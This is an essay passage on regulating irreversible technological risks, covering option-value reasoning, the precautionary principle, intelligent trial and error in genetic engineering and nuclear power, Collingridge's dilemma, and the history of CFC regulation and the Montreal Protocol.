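Two papers from 1974, Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Claude Henry's *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty*, showed why an irreversible project should face a stricter test than a reversible one. If people expect to learn more, going ahead now destroys their chance to use what they learn. That chance has a value, which economists call option value, even for someone who doesn't mind risk. In *Environmental Policy Making*, the economist Jeffrey Harris gives the resulting rule that a project should proceed only if its expected net benefit exceeds the option value of waiting for more information.

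Suppose that an activity yields 10 in each of two periods. There is a 10 percent chance that it is dangerous, in which case starting it in either period causes a single irreversible loss of 150. The expected value of starting now is

10 + 10 − (0.1 × 150) = 5.

Starting immediately is worth 5 and never starting is worth 0, so an ordinary cost-benefit test favours starting. But suppose people will find out by the end of the first period whether the activity is dangerous, even if nobody has started it. They can wait, give up the first period's benefit of 10, and start only if the activity turns out to be safe. Waiting is then worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, which is better than starting immediately.

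If waiting teaches them nothing, they reach the second period with the same risk and half the benefit. Starting then would be worth 10 − 15 = −5, so they would do better never to start. Waiting is therefore worth 0, and starting now is the best choice.

Finally, suppose that the harm shows itself during the first period and that people can stop it at a cost of 20 by ending the activity. There is a 90 percent chance that they collect 20 and a 10 percent chance that they collect 10 and lose 20:

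(0.9 × 20) + 0.1 × (10 − 20) = 17.

| | Start now | Wait one period | Never start |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Waiting reveals the truth; harm is irreversible** | 5 | 9 | 0 |
| **Waiting teaches nothing; harm is irreversible** | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| **Waiting reveals the truth; harm can be stopped at 20** | 17 | 9 | 0 |

Everyone who uses this table agrees about the benefits and the chance of danger, but they can still recommend opposite policies. They disagree about whether people can learn about a danger without running the risk, and whether people can stop the harm once they see it.

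Before the first atomic test, some physicists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They could investigate this by calculation, without setting off a bomb, so it made sense to delay the test until they had. Wildavsky thought that most knowledge about new technologies comes from using them. If he was right, a society that bans a technology until it knows more will wait a long time, because the ban prevents most of the learning. He also expected a resilient society to keep most harms small. Bostrom and Ord reply that some harms would be too large or too fast to stop.

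Waiting is better than starting now if the chance that it will reveal the truth is above 5/9, or about 56 percent. If waiting would certainly reveal the truth but people might also catch the harm in time, starting now is better when the chance of catching it is above one third.

That last result depends heavily on the size of the loss. If the irreversible loss is 1,500 instead of 150, starting now is the better choice only if people have at least about a 95 percent chance of catching the harm. This is the most persuasive part of the case for foresight, because it shows that a fairly reliable safeguard isn't good enough when the loss is that large.

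The larger loss also creates a problem for people who recommend a pause. If people learn nothing by waiting, starting is worth −130 now and in every later period, so the best choice is never to start. A policy of waiting for more knowledge then becomes a permanent ban. Those who recommend a pause therefore need to explain what people will learn during it, or else defend the ban.

### Irreversible precautions

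In the example, the only harm from waiting is the lost benefit. Real precautions can cause other harms, and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made this his main objection to the precautionary principle. He accepted mild versions of the principle, which allow regulators to act before the evidence is complete. Strong versions require regulators to block an activity until its supporters have shown that it is safe. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), Sunstein argued that a regulator who applied a strong version consistently would have to reject every option, including doing nothing.

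If an agency approves a new heart drug, side effects might kill some patients, but if it holds the drug back for five more years of tests, others might die for lack of it. Nobody can prove that either choice is safe. Wildavsky had already complained that bans on new products leave old dangers in place, but Sunstein went further, arguing that the strong precautionary principle gives no guidance at all. It seems to give guidance only because people notice some of the risks and overlook the rest. For example, they tend to notice dangers that are vivid or recent, and to fear losing what they have more than missing a gain.

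The difficulty remains when the stakes are global. In a case study printed with Beckstead and Ord's chapter, the Cambridge researchers Huw Price and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh discuss a proposal to cool the Earth by pumping sulphate particles into the high atmosphere. The particles might have catastrophic side effects, and if people later stopped pumping, the temperature might rise dangerously fast. But once the technology exists, they write, "even a decision to do nothing is still a decision", and it would leave the original warming in place.

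Sunstein still saw a place for precaution, and in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) he proposed two narrower principles. When a harm would be irreversible and regulators know little about its size or likelihood, they should be willing to spend something to keep the option of preventing it later. This applies the reasoning of Arrow, Fisher and Henry to law. When a catastrophe is possible, regulators should take special precautions against the worst case, partly because people tend to underrate enormous losses and politicians like to put off costs whose benefits will arrive long after they leave office. These principles are much easier to defend than the strong version because they have regulators judge how much precaution is worth paying for instead of demanding proof of safety.

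Even so, a regulator can't decide whether to act or wait based on irreversibility alone, because regulation can be irreversible too. A company that builds a factory to comply with a new rule doesn't get its money back if the rule turns out to be unnecessary. An agency that bans a harmless product may lose the public trust it needs to enforce its next ban. Harris found that officials often cite or assume such losses when they decide to wait for more evidence.

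He replied that waiting can be just as hard to undo. In the late 1970s American carmakers planned to switch a quarter of their passenger cars to diesel engines, which would have increased the public's exposure to diesel particles about a thousandfold. Laboratory tests showed that extracts from the particles caused mutations, but there was almost no good evidence about cancer in humans, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) expected that getting it would take up to five years. Meanwhile the industry would be investing billions of dollars in diesel engines. The more it spent, the harder it would be for the EPA to impose strict limits, so the companies had a reason to spend quickly. The EPA went ahead with a moderate limit of 0.6 grams per mile and postponed a stricter one of 0.2. In the end few people bought diesel cars, which gave the agency more time and left the carmakers' threat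 untested.

The worked example leaves out this kind of contest by treating the second period as the same whether or not people wait. Others may use the delay to make the activity harder to stop, which would make waiting worth less than 9.

Harris concluded that agencies should take small regulatory steps early that produce information and cost little to reverse. The EPA did this with cyanazine, a weedkiller used mainly on corn. In 1985, after cyanazine turned up in a small share of sampled wells in five states, the agency restricted its use where it might reach groundwater and required the manufacturers to monitor water supplies. By 1988, samples from 200 vulnerable wells had shown no detectable residue, and the agency lifted the groundwater restrictions. The main lasting effect was a different warning label. So the economics of irreversibility can support something close to Lindblom's method,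 if regulators start before the danger has grown and their first steps are strong enough to contain it.

The dangers that concern Ord may need stronger precautions than a label, and those precautions could be very hard to reverse. Bostrom observed that a ban on ozone-destroying chemicals can work even if some people break it, whereas a single breach of a ban on self-replicating robots could be fatal. He later examined how much policing a world with such technologies might need. An authority able to prevent every breach, everywhere and for ever, would have extraordinary power, and people might be unable to remove it if it became tyrannical. By Ord's definition, a tyranny that could not be removed would be an existential catastrophe. Ord admitted to Fitch that institutions determined never to fail might overreach without anybody recognising it, and he called this "an enduring challenge".

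## The case for trial and error with protections built in

An institution that must never fail needs enormous power and near-perfect foresight. Morone and Woodhouse assume instead that people who run complex technologies will keep making mistakes. They look for ways to keep each mistake bearable and make sure somebody notices it. If a problem doesn't suit trial and error, they argue, regulators should change the conditions until it does.

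The two reached this view by studying how the United States had regulated toxic chemicals, nuclear power, genetic engineering and two threats to the atmosphere. They began by assuming that the government had done this badly. They found that no catastrophe had occurred and that regulators had often acted sensibly, though no agency had used every sensible strategy and luck had played a part.

### Five strategies

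The first strategy is to protect against the worst outcome. A mistake usually leads to disaster through a chain of events, which regulators can interrupt at several points:

| What regulators do | Example for a nuclear reactor |
|---|---|
| Forbid the activity | Allow no reactors |
| Limit it | Cap the size or number of reactors |
| Stop a mistake from causing an accident | Require emergency cooling in case a pipe breaks |
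| Contain the accident | Require a nearly gas-tight building around the reactor |
| Reduce the harm afterwards | Give out potassium iodide pills to protect people's thyroids |

A ban is the safest option and usually the most expensive. Morone and Woodhouse consider containment ideal where possible, because it lets people keep the technology and survive its accidents.

The second strategy is to err on the side of caution, since regulators don't know how bad or how likely the danger is. Early reactor designers planned for the worst accident they thought credible, rather than the most likely one. Regulators can also require a company to show that its product is safe, instead of waiting for somebody else to prove it dangerous. But caution can become unworkable. The Delaney Clause in American food law bans even trivial amounts of any additive that causes cancer in animals. Chemists could eventually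 find traces of something questionable in almost every food, and regulators rarely applied the clause.

Testing, the third strategy, lets people learn about a danger without waiting for it to do harm. In July 1985 engineers in Idaho cut off the coolant to a small reactor to see what radioactive material would escape. Tests like this answer narrow questions. Melting down a full-sized reactor would be dangerous and would show only one of the many ways a meltdown can unfold.

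The fourth strategy, learning from experience, takes more preparation than it seems to. During the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open while the instruments showed it as closed. A similar problem had already occurred at another reactor, Davis-Besse, but the report was lost among the thousands that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission received. After the accident, the industry set up an institute to sort through such reports. Companies also have a reason not to propose safer designs, because they may then have to rebuild their existing reactors to match.

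Finally, regulators have to set priorities. American businesses were using more than 60,000 chemicals in the 1980s, and scientists had adequately tested only about 2,000 of them for cancer. Morone and Woodhouse also want governments to compare risks across technologies. They cite estimates that highway safety programmes cost about $140,000 per life saved, while one safety device for reactors cost $3 billion. They would rather have regulators deal with neglected dangers than spend years refining protections that already work.

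As the evidence comes in, regulators tighten the first precautions if the danger looks worse than they feared and relax them if it looks milder. This helps people who disagree about a technology agree on what to do next, because those who fear it get strict rules at the start and those who trust it get a chance to show that the rules are unnecessary.

### Genetic engineering from 1971 to 1982

In Morone and Woodhouse's view, American biologists came closest to using the whole system when they began splicing genes from one organism into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. In 1971 the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into a bacterium common in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the bacterium might infect a laboratory worker and start an epidemic of an unknown disease, so Berg cancelled the experiment.

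In July 1974 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences published a letter in *Science* and *Nature* asking researchers to postpone the most worrying experiments. Scientists observed the pause voluntarily. The following February, at a four-day international conference at Asilomar in California, they agreed to extend the pause for especially risky work and allow the rest under safety rules. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government agency that funded much of the research, issued formal guidelines in June 1976.

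The NIH banned six kinds of experiment, though it could make exceptions. Researchers could not use more than ten litres of culture, release altered organisms outdoors or work with DNA from certain disease-causing microbes. They also could not use genes for toxins that harm vertebrates, create certain plant diseases or transfer drug resistance to disease-causing microbes.

For everything else, the guidelines required more containment as the possible hazard increased. The riskier permitted experiments needed laboratories with air locks, showers and equipment to decontaminate the air. The NIH also required biological containment, which meant using bacteria too feeble to survive outside the laboratory. Most researchers used K-12, a laboratory strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. The two kinds of containment back each other up well because a broken air lock does not make the bacteria any more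 likely to survive outside.

Researchers then tested whether the bacteria could escape, spread and cause disease. Volunteers swallowed up to ten billion K-12 bacteria, all of which died within days. Another team tested the stools of 64 laboratory workers over two years and never found the strain. But infectious disease experts warned that antibiotics, starvation or an unusual diet might help the bacteria settle in the gut.

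In a worst-case experiment, researchers tried to make something dangerous by putting a virus's DNA into *E. coli* and giving the bacteria to mice. Only one of thirteen combinations made the mice ill, and it did so much less often than the virus itself. Most scientists concluded that the altered bacteria were safer to handle than the virus. Several critics replied that the one infection had taken a route that did not exist before gene splicing. In a similar experiment, hamsters developed tumours only when researchers inserted two copies of the virus at once, which could conceivably happen by accident.

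As confidence grew, the NIH relaxed its rules. In 1978 it reduced the biological containment required for K-12 experiments to the lowest level, and in 1981 it exempted most of them from the guidelines. By the spring of 1982 it no longer prohibited any category of experiment. Public alarm had peaked in 1977, when members of Congress proposed sixteen bills to regulate the research, none of which reached a floor vote.

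Critics suspected that scientists had united to keep outsiders from regulating them, and that the NIH was poorly placed to judge research it funded. Morone and Woodhouse reply that the Atomic Energy Commission also both funded and regulated its field, yet experts on nuclear power kept arguing. They think biologists agreed because they could test their fears. This explanation is reasonable, but it doesn't rule out self-interest, because strict rules would have restricted the biologists' own experiments, whereas nuclear rules mostly restricted industry.

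Good management is also hard to separate from luck. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, suggests that so little may have been known that the risk assessment was closer to a ritual, and the decision to go ahead was a gamble that succeeded. The feeding tests are evidence against this, because the bacteria could have survived, which would have given the NIH a reason to keep its rules. But those tests were on K-12, and the NIH later approved other hosts too.

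The biologists also had unusually favourable conditions. They were few, knew one another and depended on public money, so a funding agency could make most of them follow its rules. They could also do useful work with a weak organism. This is much harder in the later research that the same article discusses, in which virologists tried to make lethal influenza viruses spread between mammals, because a virus too weak to spread would defeat the purpose. The US government suspended funding for that research while experts assessed the risks.

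### Reactors that outgrew their containment

Nuclear engineers started with much the same approach but lost their best protection when they built larger reactors. In the late 1940s the Atomic Energy Commission kept reactors away from people and built most of the early ones in the Idaho desert. When scientists at General Electric wanted a reactor near Schenectady, New York, they proposed enclosing it in a gas-tight steel sphere. Submarine crews could not move away from their reactor or fit such a sphere around it, so the engineers concentrated on preventing accidents with wide safety margins and backup systems. By the late 1950s the commission required commercial power stations to have both containment and measures to prevent accidents.

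Containment made regulation simpler. If a building could hold the effects of the worst credible accident, regulators didn't need to predict every way an accident might start.

The largest reactor running in the early 1960s produced 200 megawatts, but companies ordered 21 reactors in 1966 that were six times as powerful. If one of these lost its coolant and its emergency cooling failed, the fuel might melt through the reactor vessel and then the floor of the building. Engineers suggested stronger buildings and a water-cooled steel "core catcher" under the reactor, but no device could protect against everything a melting core might do. In 1967 the commission therefore decided to rely mainly on preventing a meltdown.

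Regulators now had to think of every sequence of faults that could melt the core, and someone could always suggest another. Each new precaution added to the cost. Reactors due to open in the early 1970s took about 3.5 hours of labour for each kilowatt of capacity, and a government study projected that this would rise to 13 to 18 hours by the mid-1980s, partly because of safety changes.

In the early 1980s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission tried to define how safe reactors had to be. One of its goals was that a reactor should add no more than 0.1 percent to its neighbours' risk of dying in an accident. Morone and Woodhouse calculate that, for a reactor with 200 people living within a mile, this allows a one-in-10,000 chance each year of an accident that kills one person. A hundred reactors that only just met the goal would average one such accident per century, so a few decades of safe operation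 could not confirm that they met it.

The accident at Three Mile Island supported both sides to some extent. Maintenance workers shut off water by mistake, a valve stuck, and operators who trusted a faulty reading turned off the emergency cooling. Nobody had foreseen that sequence, which is an argument against relying on prevention. But the building trapped most of the radioactive material that escaped from the core, even though regulators no longer counted on it to do so in every accident.

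*Social Control of Technological Risks* counts nuclear power as a success for risk management, despite the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, which killed about 35 people soon afterwards and which experts expected to cause some 4,000 cancer deaths. It credits layers of backup systems and the small number of competent operators, whom regulators can watch closely. So reactors remained manageable without guaranteed containment, but they became very expensive, and nobody could say when they were safe enough. Capping their size would have preserved guaranteed containment but probably sacrificed some economies of scale.

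### Slow feedback and unclear causes

Containment deals with severe consequences. For slow feedback, Morone and Woodhouse recommend trying several options at once, as the Manhattan Project did with uranium and engineers did with submarine and power reactors in the 1950s. This saves time in finding out which design works, but it helps much less when the harm itself is slow. A cancer may appear twenty or thirty years after exposure to a chemical, and introducing ten chemicals at once would not shorten that delay. Regulators then have to depend on animal tests or on studies of workers who were heavily exposed years earlier.

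When causes are unclear, policymakers can control for other influences, usually by running a pilot programme. A police department could put extra officers on some subway lines and leave similar lines alone, so that changes in the economy or the weather would affect both groups. Morone and Woodhouse admit that politics often obstructs such experiments and that the results can still be ambiguous, as they were in American trials of income support in the 1970s. The alternative is to choose a more modest goal that people know how to reach, which Wildavsky called a "strategic retreat from objectives". For example, some criminal justice officials gave up trying to reform offenders and aimed only to keep them off the streets for a while. Morone and Woodhouse regard this as an admission of failure.

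### Collingridge's dilemma

The first precautions matter so much partly because regulators find it easier to relax a rule than to impose one on an established industry. The British scholar David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). People can easily change a new technology, but they don't yet know what harm it will do, and by the time they can see the harm, he wrote, "control has become costly and slow".

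*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) explains Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 a government could have changed how people built and used cars without much trouble, but nobody could predict air pollution or the effects of lead in petrol. By the time people understood the damage, so many other industries and habits depended on the car that changing it meant changing them too.

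Collingridge doubted that better forecasts would solve the problem. He advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that they can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply and soon repair the small damage it does. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) sets out his related advice to keep several technologies available and, when the cost of a correction is unknown, to choose the option with low fixed costs, so that less is wasted if people have to abandon it. He was wary of technologies with large units, long lead times, heavy capital costs and specialised infrastructure, and he found these features in nuclear power, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle.

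Suppose that a country expects to need another 1,000 megawatts of electricity in ten years. It can start one large power station now for $1 billion, or build ten small ones as demand grows, for $120 million each. If the forecast is right, the small stations cost $200 million more. But if demand grows by only 400 megawatts, the country can stop after four small stations, having spent $480 million instead of $1 billion. If these are the only two possibilities and *q* is the chance of the lower demand, the small stations are cheaper on average when

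1,200(1 − *q*) + 480*q* < 1,000,

which is true if *q* is above about 28 percent.

Croy objects that Collingridge cannot recommend flexibility without relying on prediction. In the example, the planners need a rough idea of *q* to know whether the small stations are worth the extra money. With a new technology, they may not know which mistakes to look for. Nobody in 1908 could have worked out the cost of monitoring exhaust fumes, since nobody knew the fumes would matter. The mistakes might also be trivial. An urgent problem, such as finding a cure for AIDS, may justify a faster and less flexible approach. Croy would settle for including some easily corrected options among those under development.

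This is a good objection, but Collingridge's rule is still useful. Planners often have a record of how wrong past forecasts were, even when they know little about the current project. They can also see from the design alone that a ten-year construction project will be hard to change halfway through.

The dilemma is also milder when a new technology does harm in a familiar way. A new kind of engine may still emit gases that chemists have studied for decades, so regulators don't have to wait for people to fall ill. *Social Control of Technological Risks* finds that most successes in environmental regulation since the 1970s involved familiar harms. The hardest cases were those in which industry was already using a substance on a large scale when scientists discovered a new way for it to cause harm.

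### Adaptive management

The ecologists C. S. Holling and Carl Walters developed a similar approach, called adaptive management, for fisheries, forests and other natural resources. Managers treat a policy as an experiment. They write down what they expect, measure what happens and revise the policy. An agency unsure how much fishing a stock can bear might allow heavier catches in one bay than in another, because it would learn more from comparing the two than from setting the same quota everywhere.

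Experience with fisheries is discouraging. Walters himself, with Ludwig and Hilborn, argued that people systematically over-exploit resources like fish, even where laws and institutions exist to restrain them. When nobody knows how much fishing is sustainable, political pressure favours the more optimistic estimate. The UCLA article rejects the bleakest conclusion, that nobody can control such risks, but accepts that the pressure is real and widespread. An agency could try to resist this pressure by announcing in advance that it will cut the quota whenever the fish count falls below a certain number. Otherwise those who profit from fishing will argue each time that the latest count is unreliable.

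Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, recommend the principles of adaptive management for regulating AI, but add that regulators must be able to act early and on a large scale. They compare this to closing borders in a pandemic, which works best before anyone has complete information about the disease.

### Hazards that nobody can contain or rehearse

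Most of these protections don't work against some dangers. Nobody can enclose the atmosphere or run a realistic small-scale test of a change in the whole climate. Regulators can still limit the activity, and people can prepare for some of the effects. But regulators have to use theory and computer models to decide how strict the limits should be, much as the advocates of foresight do. Morone and Woodhouse admit that the natural environment had so far been more forgiving than anyone could reasonably have expected.

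They concede that a crisis is harder still, since it leaves no room for either trial and error or careful analysis. They suggest making the mistakes beforehand in simulations, as pilots and air traffic controllers already do when training for emergencies. They doubt that a president and his top advisers would sit through such exercises, but suggest that the officials directly below those advisers should.

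Simulation lets people make otherwise fatal mistakes without harm, and it probably prepares them to stay calm and look for ways to gain time. But an exercise includes only the failures its designers thought of. Operators could not have rehearsed the accident at Three Mile Island, because nobody had predicted it. An enemy may also deliberately do something the exercises left out. *Averting Catastrophe* covers only accidental harm from civilian technology, though Morone and Woodhouse thought military technology was almost certainly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

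Protections can also fail through neglect. In late 1984 a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked a gas that killed at least 2,000 people. Somebody had turned off the storage tank's cooling unit, apparently to save money. The equipment for burning off escaping gas was out of service, and the spare tank that should have been empty was full. Staff ignored the rising pressure because the gauges often malfunctioned. A plant can run for years in this condition without an accident, which may lead its managers to think they don't need the protections.

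### Muddling through or planning

Lindblom thought policy could improve even if everyone involved simply pursued their own interests. Morone and Woodhouse's regulators have to be more deliberate and plan ahead. Before the first experiment, they consider what the worst outcome might be and what would contain it, and they prepare to look for evidence that would justify changing the rules.

Trial and error with protections built in demands much less knowledge than the comprehensive planning that Lindblom attacked. In 1976 the NIH had to identify some serious dangers and require barriers that would work against many of them. It did not have to predict the benefits of genetic engineering or calculate the probability of an epidemic. Each later test addressed a limited question, and the agency adjusted its rules in response. Morone and Woodhouse contrast this with the nuclear experts who hoped that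 a single calculation of risk would settle whether reactors were safe.

Woodhouse and Collingridge later worked together and offered intelligent trial and error as a supplement to Lindblom's disjointed incrementalism. In *Incrementalism dead yet flourishing*, Bendor quotes a complaint that disjointed incrementalism "has not spawned a lively research tradition". Collingridge and Woodhouse had started from somewhat different positions. Genus and Stirling report that Collingridge wanted people to avoid any decision they couldn't take in small steps. That standard would rule out large nuclear reactors. Morone and Woodhouse would allow a country to build them if it could make them forgiving enough of mistakes.

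Critics of muddling through can fairly say that the most important step in this approach is theirs. The first precautions have to come before the first disaster, so somebody has to suspect the danger in advance. Berg's colleagues suspected it before he had spliced any genes. But companies began using fluorocarbons in refrigerators in the 1930s, and about forty years passed before anyone suspected that the chemicals could damage the ozone layer.

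## Ozone depletion

Refrigerator makers adopted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) because they were safer than the gases they replaced. Ammonia, methyl chloride and sulphur dioxide could poison people, but CFCs react with almost nothing. Manufacturers later used CFCs in aerosol cans because they did not contaminate the contents. Wildavsky could have cited CFCs as a new technology that removed old dangers. But CFCs are so stable that they last long enough to reach the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation.

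Ozone depletion is a demanding test of stepwise policy because the harm is global, appears decades after its cause and is partly irreversible. The ozone layer can recover, but its recovery will not undo the skin cancers people develop in the meantime. Bostrom classed ozone loss as a disaster humanity could endure, so success here does not show that governments could correct a mistake that threatened extinction.

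### How CFCs destroy ozone

Two chemists at the University of California, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, published the warning in *Nature* in June 1974. They proposed that winds carry CFCs up to the stratosphere, which can take ten years, and that ultraviolet light there breaks the molecules apart and frees their chlorine. The chlorine then attacks ozone (O₃) in a cycle:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

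A chlorine atom is freed again after it reacts with ozone, so a single atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules. Molina and Rowland estimated that each 1 percent loss of ozone would cause 2 percent more skin cancer.

CFCs can take up to a century to break down. If a gas lasts 100 years on average, 61 percent of what is in the air today will still be there in 50 years, and 37 percent in 100. Even after a complete ban, most of the gas would therefore stay in the air for decades.

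The damage was also hard to detect. As Morone and Woodhouse explain, ozone levels can vary by 25 percent from day to day and also differ by season and place. Most scientists doubted that measurements could confirm the theory until about 5 percent of the ozone was gone. A government that waited for such proof would have committed itself to much larger losses.

Scientists therefore tested the theory in parts. Using weather balloons, they found CFCs in the stratosphere in about the predicted amounts, with only traces at the greatest heights, where ultraviolet light was expected to destroy them. In laboratories, CFC molecules released chlorine under ultraviolet lamps. Researchers using U-2 aircraft and balloons found more hydrochloric acid in the upper atmosphere than lower down, which suggested that chlorine was producing the acid there. Within about a year, even the industry accepted that CFCs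 reached the stratosphere and broke up, but it still disputed whether the effect on ozone was large enough to matter.

### The aerosol ban and the stalled cap

The American Chemical Society complained that restricting CFCs would be the first regulation based entirely on "an unverified scientific prediction". In 1977, Congress nevertheless allowed the EPA to restrict aerosols if it could reasonably anticipate a danger to health or welfare, without showing that anyone had suffered harm. A National Research Council (NRC) report recommended waiting for more study, but the EPA banned most aerosol uses of CFCs in 1978.

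The American ban on CFCs in spray cans was a small but well-chosen step. Manufacturers had already begun to replace CFCs in the cans, and products such as spray deodorant were less necessary than refrigerators. American aerosols also accounted for a large share of the world's CFC production, so the United States could reduce the global danger considerably by acting alone. Morone and Woodhouse describe the ban as a way to gain time for research.

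The EPA tried to use that time by proposing, in 1980, a ceiling on total American CFC production and an auction of production rights under it. The plan drew about two thousand formal complaints, many from a coalition of some five hundred companies. In March 1982 the agency announced that it would soon propose limits at 1981 levels, but it never did. Sweden, Canada, Denmark and Norway banned CFC aerosols, but most European countries did not. The European Economic Community stopped the construction of new CFC plants, which made no real difference to emissions because existing plants had spare capacity.

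Lindblom had counted on small steps following one another quickly, but here they stopped after the first. That step was the easiest and had removed the product that worried the public most, while the remaining uses were more valuable and had better-organised defenders.

### Falling estimates and the Antarctic hole

The case for further limits also seemed to be weakening. Scientists revised their computer models almost every year, and after 1979 the predicted ozone loss fell sharply.

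| Year | Estimated eventual loss of ozone | What happened to policy and use |
|---|---|---|
| 1979 | NRC: about 16.5 percent | The EPA proposed its production cap the next year |
| 1982 | NRC: 6 to 12 percent | The EPA promised limits but did not propose them |
| 1983 | NRC: 2 to 4 percent, with a possible gain of 1 percent | CFC sales began to rise again after nearly a decade of decline |
| 1984–85 | Harvard researchers: about 15 percent if use kept growing | An environmental group sued the EPA to demand stricter rules |

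Each forecast of ozone loss combined a calculation about chemistry with a guess about future CFC production. The 1979 panel reached 16.5 percent by assuming that production stayed constant. If production grew by 7 percent a year until 2000, the panel expected a loss of at least 30 percent. Morone and Woodhouse criticise the NRC for not giving policy-makers a separate forecast for each rate of growth. A minister who read "2 to 4 percent" in 1983 could not easily tell that the forecast would no longer hold if CFC sales recovered.

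Scientists had also misunderstood the chemistry. In May 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that springtime ozone above their station at Halley Bay had fallen by about a third since the 1960s, which no model had predicted. NASA's satellites had recorded the same low values, but its software had flagged them as possible errors, and its scientists were still checking them when the British paper appeared.

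By then the best models included about two hundred chemical reactions, over twice as many as in 1974, and researchers had good reason to think them more accurate. But modellers had mostly considered reactions between gases. Over Antarctica, a ring of winds called the polar vortex traps air cold enough for thin clouds to form in the stratosphere. On the surface of the cloud particles, compounds that normally keep chlorine inactive turn into forms that sunlight can split in spring. The freed chlorine then destroys ozone very quickly.

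This episode is evidence against steering policy by the latest forecast. An incrementalist following the NRC's figures would have mistakenly relaxed in 1983, and so would a comprehensive planner using the same models. Continuing to measure ozone proved more useful than either approach. The British had measured it at Halley Bay since the 1950s, long before anyone suspected CFCs, and without that record they could not have shown how much had been lost.

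### From a research treaty to the Montreal Protocol

Two months before the British paper appeared, governments had signed a treaty on ozone research and agreed to meet again in 1987 to consider controls. Morone and Woodhouse, writing shortly before that meeting, gave little reason to expect much from it. They saw no institution strong enough to make countries take a global view. They argued that any country that restricted CFCs would penalise its own industry with little influence on the others. They also thought CFC use had spread too widely for any country to repeat what the United States had achieved in 1978.

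On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Economic Community signed the Montreal Protocol. Industrial countries agreed to freeze their use of CFCs at 1986 levels and then halve it by 1998. Developing countries got ten more years. The treaty also froze the use of halons, fire-extinguishing chemicals that contain bromine.

The negotiators agreed to all this before anyone had established the cause of the Antarctic hole. The hole had alarmed people, but governments acted mainly on a theory and a forecast. That same month, scientists were flying research aircraft into the hole from southern Chile. They found that ozone fell steeply where chlorine monoxide, the ClO in the cycle above, was abundant. This was the strongest evidence yet that CFCs were causing the hole, but it came too late to influence the treaty.

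A cut of one half was still far too little, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose a gas lasts 100 years on average and its emissions have long grown by 5 percent a year. The air then holds about 17 years' worth of current emissions:

1 ÷ (0.05 + 0.01) ≈ 16.7.

About 1 percent of that stock breaks down each year, which equals roughly 17 percent of a year's emissions. If countries halve their emissions, they still add three times as much each year as breaks down, so the concentration keeps rising towards three times its present level. They have to cut emissions by about 83 percent to keep the concentration from rising.

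The 1987 treaty slowed the growth of the danger without ending it. Its value depended on whether governments would strengthen it, and they soon did. In 1988 an international panel reported that ozone had already declined over the Northern Hemisphere, and within days DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, announced that it would stop making them. In London in 1990 governments agreed to end the use of CFCs in industrial countries by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they moved the date up to 1996. Developing countries followed in 2010.

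### How governments revise the treaty

The negotiators had expected to get the numbers wrong, so they included in the treaty a procedure for changing them. The procedure requires governments to reassess the controls at least every four years, using advice from expert panels. According to the World Meteorological Organization's *Ozone Assessment Panel Meeting* (2026), the scientific panel also alerts governments to important new issues between its main reports. Other panels study substitutes and the effects of ultraviolet radiation.

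Governments can then tighten the limits on any chemical already in the treaty through an "adjustment." They try to reach consensus, and if they fail, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided it includes majorities of both developing and industrial countries. An adjustment binds every member about six months later, without new votes in national parliaments. Only adding new chemicals requires an amendment, which countries must ratify individually. Strengthening an existing limit is therefore much easier than creating one was for the EPA in 1980.

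The treaty's trade rules keep a country from staying out and taking over everyone else's market, a problem that had worried Morone and Woodhouse. Members may not buy CFCs from countries outside the treaty or sell to them, and the ban later extended to some products containing CFCs. As more countries joined, those that stayed out lost access to more of the market for these goods.

Poorer countries also needed a reason to join, since they had caused little of the damage and wanted refrigerators. In 1990 the members created the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' extra costs of switching to other chemicals. China and India joined soon afterwards. An executive committee manages the fund, while UN agencies and the World Bank carry out most of the projects, according to WMO's *Expanding the Watch*. In November 2026 members agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, including $335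 million left over from earlier years, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty.

The substitutes needed correcting too. Industry first replaced many CFCs with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less harm to ozone, and later with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do none but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016, governments agreed in the Kigali Amendment to reduce HFCs. Chatham House, a London policy institute, points out that a complete American-led draft had existed for years before enough governments were ready to accept it. World production and use of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell the next year, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that the amendment will avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

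### The world avoided

To estimate what the treaty prevented, Paul Newman and colleagues (2009) simulated a world in which nobody regulated ozone-depleting chemicals and production grew by 3 percent a year. Their model combined chemistry, sunlight and air movements, so changes in ozone could alter temperatures and winds, which in turn altered the ozone. The simulated world lost 17 percent of its 1980 ozone by 2020 and 67 percent by 2065, and its polar ozone holes lasted all year.

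In the simulation, some of the loss was sudden. Ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics held steady until about 2053 and then almost disappeared within five years, because the air there had cooled enough for the kind of reactions that occur over Antarctica. By 2060, summer levels of the ultraviolet radiation that burns skin had more than doubled in the northern mid-latitudes. Tropical ozone readings in 2050 would have given no warning of the collapse, which is the threshold problem Lustick described.

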